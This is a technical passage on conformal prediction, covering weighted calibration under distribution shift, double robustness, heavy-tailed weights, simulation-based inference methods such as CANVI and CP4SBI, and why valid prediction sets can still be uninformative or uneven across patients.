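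Suppose the base model predicts so badly in region B that every score there is higher than every score in A. With a large calibration set and a 90% target, the threshold covers all of A and half of B. Coverage is $0.8 + 0.1 = 90\%$ under the estimate but $0.5 + 0.25 = 75\%$ under $Q$, so the actual loss is 15 points.

The loss is smaller than the bound because the set still covers half of region B. In this example, the difference between coverage under $\hat Q$ and coverage under $Q$ is the error in B's share, 0.3, multiplied by the difference between coverage in A and coverage in B, which is 0.5. The same calculation works for other estimates:

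| Estimated share of B | Total variation distance from $Q$ | Coverage that the bound guarantees | Actual coverage under $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no correction) | 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 70% | 83% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 60% | 94% |

In the top row, the set covers all of A and none of B, and coverage equals the lower bound, so no better bound is possible from the total variation distance alone. The bottom row has the same distance as the second row but loses no coverage, because its estimate gives too much weight to the region with the larger errors. If the scores had the same distribution in both regions, none of these estimates would affect coverage.

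The example also shows why the factor ½ requires rescaled weights. Multiplying the weights 0.89 and 2 by 0.625 gives 0.56 and 1.25, which produce the same prediction sets but have a mean absolute error of 0.375. With the factor ½, the bound on the coverage loss would be about 19 points. But at a target of 80%, the sets would cover all of A and none of B, a loss of 30 points. Without the ½, the bound is 37.5 points, which is still correct.

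Lei and Candès's bound can fail when deployment includes patients of a kind that never occurs in calibration. They extend the bound to this case on the grounds that such patients have infinite weight and so get an infinite interval. That works if the estimated weight is infinite too, but a model could easily give these patients a finite one. Suppose 30% of deployment patients are of a new kind, the clinic leaves all weights at 1, and its prediction sets cover none of the new patients. Coverage falls from 90% to 63%, a loss of 27 points, but half the mean weight error under $P$ is 15 points, because that average leaves out patients who never occur under $P$. Mittal and Gupta exclude this case by assumption.

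### Weights from a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model that treats the deployment distribution as unknown might supply the weights. Each theory in the model describes one possible deployment population. If the clinic knows $P$, it can compute the weights from the posterior predictive distribution of the features.

With an exact posterior, this gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ on average over the theories, weighted by their posterior probability. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and 30% of deployment patients are in region B under the first and 70% under the second. The posterior predictive probability of region B is then 50%, so the sets cover all of A and 80% of B. Coverage averages 90%, but it is 94% if the first theory is correct and 86% if the second is.

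An approximate posterior lowers this average. If a network gives the 30% theory a probability of 0.9 where the exact posterior gives 0.5, the posterior predictive share of B falls to 34%. Coverage is then 91% under one theory and 79% under the other, or 85% when averaged over the exact posterior.

The clinic may also have to learn $P$ from data, in which case errors in both densities affect the weights. Suppose the model of $Q$ is exactly right, but the model of $P$ puts 0.2 on B instead of 0.1. Dividing the modeled density of $Q$ by that of $P$ gives weights of 0.625 and 2.5. Weighting the real calibration patients this way produces a distribution with 31% in B, and coverage under $Q$ is 84% in the example above. Checking only the model of the deployment population would not reveal the error.

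Mittal and Gupta relate the weight error to a quantity that machine-learning practitioners already track. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the classifier's average log loss exceeds that of the best possible classifier, $\rho$ the share of deployment cases in the classifier's data, and $\gamma$ a limit that keeps the classifier's probabilities between $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$. Then

$$E_P|w-\hat w| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{2}} .$$

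In practice, the best possible loss is unknown, so the user has to bound $\Delta$ another way. The formula can also be very pessimistic. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, an excess loss of only 0.0001 allows for a coverage loss of up to 28 percentage points.

A small labelled sample from deployment gives a more direct check. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proposes comparing the weighted distribution of calibration scores with the distribution of scores in that sample. If they differ by more than chance would explain, either the weights are wrong or the relationship between features and outcomes has changed. Agreement does not prove that the weights are right or that the relationship is unchanged, because the test cannot detect errors that leave the distribution of scores the same. With enough labelled deployment patients, the clinic could calibrate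 on them directly, without weights.

### When an accurate base model makes up for bad weights

Wrong weights do no harm if coverage is the same in every region. Lei and Candès use this fact to show that an accurate base model can compensate for bad weights. Their base model estimates a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome for each patient, for example the 5% and 95% quantiles, and their score is

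$$s(x,y) = \max\{\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x) - y,\; y - \hat q_{\text{hi}}(x)\}.$$

The score is positive if the outcome falls outside the base model's interval and negative if it falls inside. When the estimated quantiles are right, 90% of patients with any given features have a score of zero or less. The weighted share of such scores is then close to 90% whatever the weights are. The threshold is therefore close to zero, and the conformal step hardly changes the interval. When the quantiles are wrong but the weights are right, the ordinary coverage proof applies. Coverage therefore approximately holds if either the quantiles or the weights are accurate, which Lei and Candès call double robustness.

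Their theorem applies in the limit as both the training set and the calibration set grow without bound. It requires either the average error of the weights or the errors of the quantiles to go to zero, with some further conditions. In the second case, the estimated weights must have a bounded moment of order above one, and the outcome's density near the true quantiles must be bounded above and away from zero.

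With finite data, accurate quantiles give a much weaker guarantee. If the estimated weights have a bounded second moment and the quantile errors are at most $\Delta_N$, the possible loss of coverage is a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/3} + \Delta_N .$$

For 1,000 calibration points, the first term alone is 0.19, and the constant is unknown. So this result can explain why coverage often holds even with bad weights, but a clinic can't use it to certify a particular set.

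The effect of wrong weights also depends on the score. Suppose the base model knows every patient's mean outcome exactly, but the outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in region A and 3 in region B. If the score is the distance from the mean and the estimated share of B is 0.2 instead of the true 0.5, coverage at a 90% target is 78%. Calibrating correct quantiles with the same wrong weights would give 90%, because those quantiles are further apart in B.

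A Bayesian base model can take its quantiles from the posterior predictive. More data will bring them close to the truth if the model is right and the computation becomes exact. But a network's approximation error may not shrink as the clinic collects more patients, because it also depends on the network's design and on how long it was trained on simulations. If the error persists, only accurate weights can protect coverage. If the same network supplies both the quantiles and the weights, one fault could make both wrong, and double robustness would not help.

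Lei and Candès ran simulations with 1,000 data points and a target coverage of 95%, estimating the weights by gradient boosting. One of their base models was Bayesian additive regression trees, which is built from many small decision trees. The model's own prediction intervals had good coverage when the noise was constant, but covered too rarely when the noise varied with the features. The weighted conformal version had almost exactly 95% coverage in all eight settings, including those with 100 features. Where the Bayesian model was already accurate, its conformal intervals were almost as narrow as its own. These simulations were a mild test of double robustness, because the true probability of treatment stayed between 0.25 and 0.5, so no correct weight was more than twice another.

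### Heavy-tailed weights

Even correct weights can make the sets unreliable or uninformative if a few calibration points have most of the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this by the effective sample size $\hat n$, computed from the calibration weights after rescaling them to sum to one. Fong and Holmes compute the same quantity for posterior samples. In the two-region example, 100 calibration points (90 in A and 10 in B) have an effective sample size of 36. In the wing-section experiment, coverage varied more between splits with the true weights than it did without a shift. The ordinary method, run on unshifted data with only $\hat n$ calibration points, showed almost the same variation as the weighted method.

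Large weights can also produce infinite sets. The threshold is infinite whenever the new patient's share of the total weight, $p_\infty(x)$, exceeds $\alpha$. If the calibration weights add up to 100 and the target is 90%, the set is infinite for any new patient whose weight is above 11.1. Such a patient is unlike almost everyone in the calibration set, so a set that excludes nothing is a reasonable answer. But infinite sets always contain the true value, so a high coverage rate may include many patients for whom the method gave no information.

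Pournaderi studies how far coverage with a single calibration set strays from the target. With known weights, a continuous score distribution under $Q$ and $m$ calibration points, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$ if

$$K^2 = E_P[w(X)^2] = 1 + \chi^2(Q \,\|\, P)$$

is finite, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. The largest possible weight is irrelevant to this rate. If the weights are unrelated to whether a score falls below the threshold, $m$ weighted points are worth about $m/K^2$ unweighted ones, in agreement with the effective sample size.

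When weights and scores are related, the effective sample size can be a poor guide to the precision of coverage. Pournaderi compares three shifts at a target of 90%, all with a $K^2$ of 16/7 and so the same effective sample size. The variance of the coverage error, multiplied by $m$, is 0.246 if the heavy weights fall on large scores, 0.206 if they are unrelated to the scores, and 0.114 if they fall on small scores. The first shift therefore needs about twice as many calibration points as the last for the same precision.

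The rate itself changes when $K^2$ is infinite. Suppose that the probability that a weight exceeds $t$ falls roughly like $t^{-p}$, with $p$ between 1 and 2, and that among extremely large weights the score no longer depends on the weight's size. The coverage error then shrinks only like $m^{-(1-1/p)}$, up to a slowly varying factor.

In one of Pournaderi's examples, a single feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in calibration but has density $\frac13 x^{-2/3}$ in deployment. A tenth of deployment cases have a feature value below 0.001. Only one of 1,000 calibration points is expected to fall there, and the threshold depends heavily on that point's score. Here $p = 3/2$, so the error shrinks like $m^{-1/3}$. Halving the error takes eight times as many calibration points, compared with four times in the ordinary case.

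A calibration point with an enormous weight can lower the threshold if its score is low, so that the sets cover too little, or raise it if its score is high, so that they cover too much. The resulting errors don't follow a normal distribution even with large samples, so a safety margin that assumes one would be invalid. The guarantee of $1-\alpha$ coverage on average over calibration sets still holds if the weights are known.

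Estimating the weights usually makes coverage more variable, but it can make coverage less variable when the estimate reuses the features of the calibration points. Pournaderi simulated a simple shift with 2,000 calibration points and estimated the weights from unlabelled features. Using two further independent samples of 2,000 each made the variance of coverage about 7% higher than with the true weights. Using the calibration points' own features and 8,000 deployment cases made it about 3% lower. Reuse helps here because errors in the estimated weights partly cancel chance imbalances among the calibration features. The theory behind this result covers large samples and weight models of limited flexibility. It does not replace the finite-sample bound, which requires independent data.

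### A fixed model under a changed policy

Mittal and Gupta tested weighted conformal prediction on a world model, a network that predicts what a robot will observe next if it takes a given action. A policy is the rule that selects the actions. A new policy may choose actions that the old one rarely took, so the model faces different inputs even though neither the model nor the robot's physics has changed. (A guardrail, which blocks outputs it predicts to be harmful, can face the same problem when users change their queries.)

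The experiment used a publicly released model and 192 recorded steps of a real robot arm picking, pushing and folding things. The score was the error in the model's prediction of the next camera image, measured on features that another network extracts from images. Errors tended to be larger for larger arm movements, with a correlation of 0.80. The experimenters made small movements more common in the calibration data and large movements more common in the test data, and varied the size of this shift. For each size, they drew 500 calibration steps and 10,000 test steps with replacement, and repeated this 50 times. The target coverage was 90%.

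| Total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ | No weights | True weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 63.7% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, the true weights ranged from 0.05 to 20. The learned weights implied a distribution within 0.9% of $Q$ in total variation distance, so the bound guaranteed at least 89.1% coverage. The bound based on the classifier's log loss guaranteed only 66.5%. No threshold was infinite at this target, and the average threshold was about 8% higher than without a shift.

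Under the strongest shift, capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%. The cap removed weight from the large movements, where the errors were largest, and the distance from $Q$ rose to 18.7%. A user who judged the weights by effective sample size alone would have chosen the capped weights despite their lower coverage.

The conditions favoured learned weights. Mittal and Gupta gave the classifier the single feature that defined the shift, and logistic regression had exactly the right form. The test steps also came from the same pool of 192 as the calibration steps, so deployment introduced no new steps. A robot that runs a new policy will reach positions it has never occupied, and a classifier would have to compare camera images instead of one number.

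For a single prediction, the correct weight is the product of two ratios. The first compares how often the robot is in its current state under the new and old policies, and the second compares how often each policy would choose the action in that state. If the robot starts from the same states under both policies, only the second ratio matters at the first step, and the robot's operators may know it exactly from the policies' code. At later steps, the new policy's earlier actions have changed which states the robot reaches, so the first ratio matters too.

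The weight for a sequence of steps is the product of the action ratios at each step. If the new policy chooses large movements five times as often as the old one, a run of five large movements has a weight of $5^5 = 3{,}125$. Mittal and Gupta's guarantee covers only one step at a time.

The standard method also requires the deployment distribution to be fixed before the calibration data are drawn. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses settings where it is not, such as when a designer uses the data collected so far to decide which cases to examine next. The deployment distribution then depends on the calibration points, and the ratio $dQ/dP$ no longer gives the right weights. Earlier work has derived different weights for one step of such feedback. A robot operator who chooses a policy by its performance on the calibration steps would need a similar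 correction or a fresh calibration set.

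## Covering theories instead of outcomes

A conformal set can cover only the kind of thing that is labeled in the calibration set. So far the labels have been outcomes, such as whether a past patient responded, which a doctor can look up. The clinic may instead want a set of theories that contains the true one. No medical record gives a drug's true response rate, but simulation can supply the missing labels.

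### Labels from a simulator

The clinic makes each labelled example by drawing a theory $\theta$ from the prior and simulating a data set $D$ from it. The theory is the label, and the data set takes the place of a patient's features. Amortized networks train on pairs of the same kind, so the clinic has to draw fresh pairs for calibration.

For each calibration pair, the network reads the data set and returns an approximate posterior $\hat\pi(\cdot \mid D)$. A common score is

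$$s(\theta, D) = \frac{1}{\hat\pi(\theta \mid D)},$$

which is large when the network gives the true theory little probability. The threshold is again the $k$-th smallest calibration score, and the set for a new data set contains every theory whose score is at most the threshold.

In the clinic's trial, three of four patients responded, and the network gave the three theories probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. Their scores are therefore 10, 1.7 and 3.3. If the simulated trials led to a threshold of 5, the set would contain the 50% and 80% theories.

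If the real theory and data are exchangeable with the simulated pairs, the rank argument guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, however poor the network is. Generating calibration points takes only computing time, so a fast simulator can supply even the 999,999 needed for an error rate of one in a million.

Interest in such guarantees grew after *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) found that all the algorithms it benchmarked could produce overconfident posteriors.

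### What the coverage averages over

The coverage probability is an average over theories drawn from the prior, data sets simulated from those theories, and calibration sets. Hermans and colleagues point out two ways to compute such an average. One can find how often the credible sets contain each theory and average over the prior, or find the exact posterior probability of each data set's credible set and average over data sets. The average doesn't determine the coverage for a single theory or the posterior probability for a single data set.

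Suppose the clinic wants to learn a drug's effect on blood pressure. The prior for the effect is N(0, 1), and a trial yields an estimate equal to the true effect plus N(0, 1) error. If the estimate is $x$, the exact posterior is N($x/2$, 0.5), where 0.5 is the variance. Suppose also that a network ignores the trial and always returns the prior. With a large calibration set and a 90% target, conformal calibration gives the interval from −1.64 to 1.64 for every trial. This interval contains 90% of effects drawn from the prior, so coverage is exactly on target.

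| Estimate in the observed trial | Exact 90% credible interval | Exact posterior probability of [−1.64, 1.64] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1.16, 1.16] | 98% |
| 2 | [−0.16, 2.16] | 82% |
| 3 | [0.34, 2.66] | 58% |
| 4 | [0.84, 3.16] | 31% |

Only about 3% of simulated trials have estimates beyond ±3, so these trials hardly affect the average. But a clinic that has observed an estimate of 3 wants to know about that trial, and its "90%" set has only a 58% chance of containing the true effect.

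Coverage also varies between theories. The network's interval never contains an effect of 2. Even the exact credible interval contains an effect of 2 in only 63% of trials, because the prior pulls the interval towards zero. Someone who doubts the prior therefore has reason to doubt the coverage.

### Choosing among several networks

A user can train a network in many ways, and conformal calibration gives all the resulting networks the same coverage. They differ in the size of their sets. Patel, McNamara and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference*, developed CANVI to pick the network with the smallest sets:

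1. Simulate a calibration set and compute a threshold for each candidate network.
2. Simulate more data sets and estimate the average size of each network's sets on them.
3. Keep the network with the smallest average size.
4. Simulate a fresh calibration set and compute that network's threshold again.

The last step restores the guarantee, which the choice in step 3 would otherwise break. It uses a second calibration set, which would be very expensive to collect from real patients but here takes only more simulation.

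The new threshold could be much higher and make the chosen network's sets larger than another candidate's. Patel and colleagues prove that this is unlikely with a large calibration set, if the networks' densities are smooth and their scores are not too sparse near the threshold. The chosen network's sets are then nearly as small as the best candidate's, apart from errors in estimating size.

CANVI was tested on networks trained with three objectives. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) and its importance-weighted version (IWBO) tend to produce posteriors that concentrate on one peak, while forward-amortized variational inference (FAVI) tends to spread probability over all the peaks. One task was to infer two parameters of ARCH, a time-series model in which the size of the noise depends on earlier noise. The other was to infer 11 properties of a galaxy from its simulated light spectrum. The target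 coverage in the table is 95%.

| Task | Training objective | Coverage of the network's own credible sets | Coverage after calibration | Average set size after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH | ELBO | 4.0% | 95.0% | 1.32 |
| ARCH | IWBO | 40.7% | 95.5% | 1.42 |
| ARCH | FAVI | 92.6% | 94.9% | 0.75 |
| Galaxy | ELBO | 68.2% | 95.0% | infinite |
| Galaxy | IWBO | 92.5% | 95.1% | 1.4 billion |
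| Galaxy | FAVI | 95.3% | 94.6% | 5.4 million |

Calibration raised the ELBO network's coverage on the ARCH task from 4% to 95%, but its sets were almost twice as large as FAVI's. On the galaxy task, the ELBO network gave some true parameters so little probability that the density cut-off rounded to zero, so its sets included every theory.

The galaxy set sizes are volumes in 11 dimensions, so small differences per parameter multiply into large differences in size. The IWBO sets have about 260 times the volume of the FAVI sets, or only about 1.7 times per parameter. Both volumes are very uncertain, with reported errors of 89% and 62%.

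Estimating set size is the hardest part of the procedure. A narrow network rarely samples the outer parts of its own calibrated set, so the few samples that land there get very large weights. On the ARCH task, where a grid gave the correct sizes, using the network's samples alone gave an estimated size of 19.4 for the FAVI sets, when the correct size was 0.75. Mixing in samples from the prior reduced the estimate to 0.84. Both estimators ranked the three networks correctly. Even a wrong ranking would not have affected coverage, because CANVI draws the final calibration set after choosing a network.

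Patel and colleagues also claim that with the exact posterior, the calibrated set would be the smallest 90% credible set for every data set. This is not true in general, because CANVI applies one density cut-off to all data sets. Suppose half of all data sets lead to a normal posterior with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half to one with a standard deviation of 3. The wider posterior has a lower peak, so the common cut-off removes more of it. At a 90% target, the credible sets contain the truth 96% of the time for data sets with the narrower posterior and 84% of the time for those with the wider one, even though the network's posterior is exact.

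### Thresholds that vary with the data

With very simple data, the clinic could calibrate for exactly the trial it observed. About 23% of simulated four-patient trials have three responses. If the clinic keeps only those, the theories that generated them are draws from the exact posterior, and a threshold computed from them gives coverage for that result. With realistic data, almost no simulated data set matches the real one, so the clinic has to use similar ones.

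*CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to make the threshold depend on the data. One, LoCart, fits a regression tree that predicts the score from the data set. The tree divides the possible data sets into regions with similar scores, and LoCart computes a separate threshold in each region.

The CDF variant keeps a single threshold but changes the score. It draws $M$ theories $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ from the network's posterior for the data set at hand and computes

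$$s'(\theta, D) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{ s(\theta_j, D) \le s(\theta, D) \},$$

the share of those draws that score no worse than $\theta$. If the network's posterior is exact and $M$ is large, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every data set. A threshold near 0.9 then gives 90% coverage for the wide posteriors in the last example as well as for the narrow ones.

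With a finite calibration set, LoCart guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ on average over the data sets in each region, while the CDF variant guarantees it only on average over all data sets. Both guarantee coverage for a single data set only asymptotically, under different conditions. LoCart needs a growing calibration set, with regions that stay well populated and become uniform enough. The CDF variant also needs more posterior draws and a network that converges to the exact posterior.

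Cabezas and colleagues bound the error that arises when the network has not converged. With enough draws, the probability that $s'$ falls below a cut-off $t$ for a given data set differs from $t$ by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, where $\delta$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's posterior differs from the exact one for that data set. A divergence of 0.02 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points.

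The network that ignores its data returns the same posterior for every trial, so the CDF score ranks theories exactly as before and the interval stays at [−1.64, 1.64]. The other variant, LoCart, can group trials with estimates near 3 and widen their interval to about [−2.41, 2.41], which contains 90% of the exact posterior. But the exact 90% interval is [0.34, 2.66], so half of LoCart's interval consists of negative effects that are very unlikely given the trial's data.

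LoCart's guarantee requires separate calibration points for growing the tree and for computing the thresholds. Cabezas and colleagues used the same points for both in their experiments, which left more points for each threshold. They report little effect on overall coverage. This is plausible because each region contained at least 300 of the 2,000 calibration points, so the tree had at most six regions and could fit little noise.

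However, overall coverage is an insensitive test of this shortcut. A tree that fits noise separates scores that happened to be low from those that happened to be high, so the thresholds for new data sets are too low in some regions and too high in others. These errors partly cancel in the average. The exact local guarantee no longer applies to the reported results, so they are only empirical measurements.

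Those measurements come from ten standard problems with a 90% target and 10,000 simulations each, 8,000 of them for training. Samples from the exact posteriors made it possible to check coverage for individual data sets, although most problems had only ten data sets with such samples. On eight of the ten problems, with a network that outputs a density, both variants came significantly closer to 90% than the alternatives, which included the network's own credible sets and CANVI's single threshold. The single threshold did best on a predator-prey model.

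The ranking depended on the number of simulations. With 2,000 simulations, LoCart did about as well as a single threshold, while the CDF variant was among the best methods on nine problems. With 20,000 simulations, each variant was among the best on seven problems, compared with five for the single threshold.

Cabezas and colleagues also measured the areas of the sets for problems with two parameters. Two of them, with 10,000 simulations, show that calibration can either enlarge or shrink a set:

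| Problem | Network's own credible set | Single threshold | LoCart | CDF variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 8.14 | 9.85 | 9.92 | 9.89 |
| Two moons (a posterior with two crescents) | 0.069 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.060 |

The network was overconfident on the Gaussian mixture and underconfident on the two moons. The local thresholds hardly changed the average area here, so they mainly helped by distributing it better across data sets. On a third problem, an epidemic model, LoCart's sets were about 15% smaller than those from a single threshold, but the difference was within the reported uncertainty.

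### Posterior samples as calibration points

*Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (Bariletto, Ho and Rinaldo, 2025) describes a method with a similar name but a different guarantee. The method starts from a single observed data set and samples from its posterior, using some samples to build a score and the rest as calibration points. It needs no simulated data, and the resulting set contains a new posterior sample with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

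The method is meant for theories that are hard to summarize, such as a division of patients into groups, where an average or an interval has no obvious meaning. The user supplies a distance $d$ between theories, and the method measures how typical a theory is by its closeness to the $S$ samples set aside for the score:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} e^{-\gamma\, d(\theta,\theta_t)} ,$$

where $\gamma$ controls how quickly the influence of a sample fades with distance. The set contains every theory that is not much less typical than the calibration samples.

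In one application, Bariletto and colleagues grouped 34 people by their brains' electrical responses to images. The 90% set excluded the division into 34 separate groups, which was less typical than all 1,000 calibration samples. The division that puts everyone in one group stayed in the set because about 14% of the calibration samples were no more typical than it was. The sampler had never produced this division, but it had produced others close enough for this one to be included.

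Bariletto and colleagues state that they always use "coverage" to mean "posterior probability content". If the samples come from the exact posterior, this guarantee is more relevant to the clinic than CANVI's, because it concerns the data set the clinic has. If they come from an approximate posterior, the guarantee is about probability under that approximation.

In the clinic's trial, the network gave the 50% theory a probability of 60%. With many samples from the network and a target of 55%, the set would contain only that theory. The set would cover 60% of new samples from the network, which meets the target, but the theory's exact posterior probability is only 37%. CANVI can correct the network's bias on average because its calibration theories come from the prior and the simulator, which do not depend on the network.

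An MCMC run can cause the same problem. If a chain is stuck on one of two peaks in the posterior, its shuffled samples are still exchangeable, so the set will contain the next sample from that chain at the nominal rate but miss the other peak. Bariletto and colleagues therefore warn that the sampler's faults carry over to their method.

They also bound the effect of dependence between samples when the chain starts in the posterior. Keeping only every $M$-th sample brings the joint distribution of $N$ calibration scores within $(N-1)\varepsilon_M$ of independent draws in total variation distance, where $\varepsilon_M$ is the largest possible distance between the posterior and the chain's distribution after $M$ steps. With 1,000 samples, the bound is 10 percentage points even when $\varepsilon_M$ is 0.0001, though they consider it crude. A network's samples are usually already independent,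 so spacing them out doesn't reduce their bias.

### When real data do not come from the simulator

CANVI and CP4SBI calibrate on simulated pairs, so their guarantees apply to real pairs only if those are exchangeable with the simulated ones. Hermans and colleagues assume a correct simulator throughout and treat any gap between simulation and reality as a separate problem. Patel and colleagues leave incorrect simulators to future work.

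The blood pressure example shows how much coverage can drop. The simulator assumes that the trial's estimate equals the effect plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the network returns the exact posterior for the clinic's prior and this simulator, its calibrated 90% interval is half the trial's estimate, plus or minus 1.16.

| How reality differs from the simulation | Actual coverage |
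|---|---|
| No difference | 90% |
| Trials overestimate every effect by 1 | 82% |
| Trials register only half of each effect, and the error has a standard deviation of 1.32 | 76% |
| True effects vary twice as much as the prior assumes | 70% |

A larger simulated calibration set would not change these figures. It would only pin down the threshold for the simulated world more precisely.

Comparing real data with simulated data can reveal some mismatches but not others. If trials overestimate every effect by 1, their estimates average 1 instead of 0, which the clinic would notice after enough trials of different drugs. But if trials register half of each effect with the larger error, the estimates have the same distribution as the simulated ones. The clinic can't detect this mismatch because it only changes how the estimates relate to the true effects, which the clinic never sees.

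As with wrong weights, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of real and simulated pairs, but the clinic cannot measure that distance from data sets alone. Patel and colleagues suggest adapting conformal methods for distribution shift. Weighting by the data set, as in ordinary covariate shift, would require each data set to have the same exact posterior in reality as in the simulation, and a wrong simulator usually changes that posterior.

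Real labels would solve the problem where they exist. If a laboratory can measure the quantity of interest directly in a few hundred cases, it can calibrate on those cases, and the simulator's errors then affect only the size of the sets. For many theories, no such measurement is possible. The clinic can observe whether its next patient responds, but it can never observe that the response rate was exactly 50%. (Scientist AI faces the same difficulty with statements about things nobody can observe.) If the true rate is 65%, none of the clinic's three theories is correct, so no set of them can contain the truth. The calibration still looks perfect, because every simulated trial comes with a correct label.

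## Valid sets that say little

A prediction set is informative if it is small enough to rule out outcomes that matter for the decision. Coverage does not require this. Even when a poor posterior leaves coverage intact, its errors affect how large the sets are, which outcomes they include and which patients' true outcomes they miss.

### A score of pure noise

Suppose a classifier must choose among ten diagnoses, and the clinic replaces its posterior with a random number generator. Each patient-diagnosis pair gets an independent score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The scores are exchangeable, so the rank argument applies. With a large calibration set and a 90% target, the threshold is close to 0.9, and each diagnosis has about a 90% chance of entering the set whether or not it is correct. The sets have the required coverage, but they contain nine of the ten diagnoses on average.

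With only two possible outcomes, 81% of patients would get a set with both outcomes, 18% a set with one outcome picked at random, and 1% an empty set. A constant score is even less useful because, as Patel and colleagues note, it puts every possible value in the set.

Real approximations are rarely this bad. More often, they get part of the posterior right, and how much worse the sets are depends on which part they get wrong.

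### A missed mode

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in half of patients and raises it in the other half, and nothing in the records shows how a given patient will react. The change in blood pressure follows N(−4, 1) or N(4, 1) with equal probability. A network that finds only the upper mode returns N(4, 1), and its 90% credible interval covers 45% of outcomes.

Split conformal prediction restores 90% coverage. The table shows the resulting sets when the score is based on the predictive density and the calibration set is large.

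| Approximate predictive | 90% conformal set | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, half the probability on each mode | [−5.64, −2.36] and [2.36, 5.64] | 6.58 |
| 10% on the lower mode | [−5.32, −2.68] and [1.52, 6.48] | 7.60 |
| 1% on the lower mode | [−5.28, −2.72] and [0.71, 7.29] | 9.15 |
| Upper mode only | [−4.84, 12.84] | 17.68 |
| One wide Gaussian centred at 0 | [−5.28, 5.28] | 10.56 |

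If the network gives all the probability to the upper mode, the score depends on the distance from 4. The interval has to reach the lower mode, so it extends equally far above 4. About a third of it lies above 7, where almost no outcomes fall. If the network gives the lower mode even 1% of the probability, the set can split in two, which nearly halves its length.

The wide Gaussian in the last row peaks at 0, although almost no patient has a change near 0. Its set is still much shorter than the one from the network that missed a mode. This fits the results of Patel and colleagues on the ARCH time-series model, where the training objective that spreads probability over all peaks gave the smallest calibrated sets.

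Some methods always return a single interval, which is longer than necessary here even with an exact posterior. The shortest such interval with 90% coverage is 10.56 long because it must include the gap between the modes. Wu and colleagues tested sets that can split into separate intervals. In a simulated regression with two equally likely modes, the average set size fell from 4.82 to 2.07.

### The wrong spread for hard patients

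An error in the predicted spread can be harder to notice than a missed mode, which makes the sets visibly large. Suppose the base model predicts every patient's mean outcome correctly but gives everyone a standard deviation of 1.5. The true standard deviation is 1 for the 80% of patients who are easy to predict and 3 for the other 20%, so the predicted spread is too wide for easy patients and too narrow for hard ones.

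The network's 90% credible intervals already cover 91% of outcomes on average, so conformal calibration hardly changes them. The first row of the table shows the result after calibration.

| Posterior and score | Easy: coverage | Easy: length | Hard: coverage | Hard: length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, same spread for everyone | 98% | 4.74 | 57% | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Exact, distance divided by spread | 90% | 3.29 | 90% | 9.87 | 4.61 |
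| Exact, predictive density | 94% | 3.74 | 75% | 6.84 | 4.36 |

The sets have 90% coverage overall but 57% coverage for hard patients. Their average length is only 3% above that of the second row, so a clinic that monitored average coverage and average length would see almost nothing wrong.

The third row shows that the problem also occurs with an exact posterior. The density score applies one density cut-off to all patients, just as the earlier example used one for all data sets. It achieves the shortest average length by covering fewer hard patients, for whom each additional percentage point of coverage adds more length.

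### Average, group and pointwise coverage

The conformal guarantee concerns average coverage, taken over all patients who might arrive. Group coverage requires the target rate within each of several groups, such as men and women. Pointwise coverage, usually called conditional coverage, requires it at every input:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x .$$

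*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a method with a nominal error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and no women, so the 5% figure is accurate for neither sex. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose statements are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25.

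A group's lowest possible coverage depends on its size. If sets miss 10% of all outcomes, a group that makes up 20% of patients could account for all the misses and have only 50% coverage. A group that makes up 10% could have no coverage.

In *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, Lei and Wasserman (2012) show that coverage can vary widely between patients even when the model is correct. In their example, the feature and the outcome are independent standard normals, so the sensible 90% interval is [−1.64, 1.64] for everyone. If the score is the joint density of feature and outcome, the accepted pairs form a disc of radius 2.15. A patient with a feature value of 0 then gets 97% coverage, a patient at 2 gets 56%, and anyone beyond 2.15 gets an empty set. The sets shrink for unusual patients because an unusual feature value lowers the score of every possible outcome.

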